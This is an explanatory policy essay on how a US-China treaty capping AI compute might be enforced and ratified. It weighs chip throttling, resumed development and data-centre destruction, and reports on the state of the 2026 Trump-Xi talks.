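Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal. The obvious things to throttle are chips, chipmaking machines and access to rented compute. If the world's compute keeps growing at its present rate, a country that holds 10% of it and can neither make nor buy more would hold only 3% a year later. The threat would work much like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, which also denied outsiders the product the treaty controlled.

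It has at least three weaknesses. The United States would need the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to cooperate. China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. And American policy on chips has been erratic. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes an August 2025 deal that let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced chips to China if 15% of the revenue went to the US Treasury. By December the government had also approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200.

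A government that earns money from chip sales will find it harder to stop them. But the United States can threaten to withhold only chips that China would otherwise get, so a total ban imposed before the talks would leave it less to bargain with, though it could then offer to lift the ban.

Another response to cheating is to resume AI development. In Gan's model, a government that detects cheating in time resumes because recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. This threat is more credible than most because carrying it out is in the government's own interest. But punishing a breach this way restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

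More drastically, Plan A proposes destroying the data centres built under the deal if it collapses. This fits Gan's model, because it would take both countries back towards the compute they had at the start, and neither could use the years of the agreement to prepare for a race.

| Response | Does it work after a country leaves? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deducting future allowances | No | It comes too late |
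| Cutting off chips and equipment | Yes | Existing chips keep running, and China can make its own |
| Resuming AI development | Yes | It restarts the race |
| Destroying new data centres | Only if the other side can reach them | It could start a war |

A government that has decided to cheat is unlikely to destroy its own best data centres, so each side would need a way to destroy the other's. Each government would have to agree in advance to let a foreign power be able to destroy some of the most valuable buildings in its country, because doing so without consent would be an attack. If both governments believed the threat, it might still make them reluctant to let the deal fail, but it would also make a false accusation of cheating very dangerous.

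### Objections at home and abroad

Critics of Plan A such as Friedman doubt that governments would accept a deal like this even if they could verify it. In the United States, a treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which voted unanimously against Kyoto's approach. But the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve the 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the inspections of American and Soviet missile sites under that treaty as evidence that rivals can check each other.

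A president could make an executive agreement without a Senate vote, but the next president could end it. President Trump ended both President Biden's reporting order and the AI Diffusion Rule within months of taking office. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask how long the United States would stay in such an agreement.

Private ownership makes the politics harder. The Soviet and American governments owned the missiles they gave up, while companies own most American AI chips. Congress would probably need to pass a law to make these companies switch off chips, and the companies could sue for compensation. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, servers cost nearly $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the 14 million H100-equivalents that the United States would give up under parity would be worth about $250 billion. Investors would certainly lobby against a tight limit. *Who Can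 Say No?* goes further and argues that they will not let companies slow down, because they have bet this money on rapid progress. That goes too far, because investors would also lose money if an AI disaster brought a sudden ban.

Countries other than the two leading powers may object that a limit would lock in those powers' lead. If allowances matched current holdings, nearly four-fifths of the world's people would share 18% of the compute. India has refused for decades to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because it lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons, and a compute treaty that froze today's shares would face the same objection. Extra allowances could persuade some of these countries to join. But if they had no use for the allowances and sold them to American companies, the leading powers would stay just as far ahead.

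This objection is strongest against a limit on all compute. A ceiling on the size of each training run would apply equally to everyone and leave a country such as India free to run existing models. It would still favour companies that had already trained a large model, unless the treaty also restricted the use of those models.

### Where the talks stand

Support for slowing AI development has grown quickly in 2026. In July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI, and in September the heads of several of them publicly endorsed a slowdown. But *Who Can Say No?* points out that a company can slow only its own work. It also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the more ambitious forms of global agreement are unlikely.

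As Trump and President Xi Jinping of China prepared to meet in Washington that month, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was also doubtful but did not rule out agreement. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss pacing AI development at their September talks. It suggested starting with a way to define urgent safety concerns and with shared AI research, which would be much easier to agree on than a cap.

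The September meeting led to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China referred to keeping AI under human control in its account. Neither government has agreed to limit its compute.
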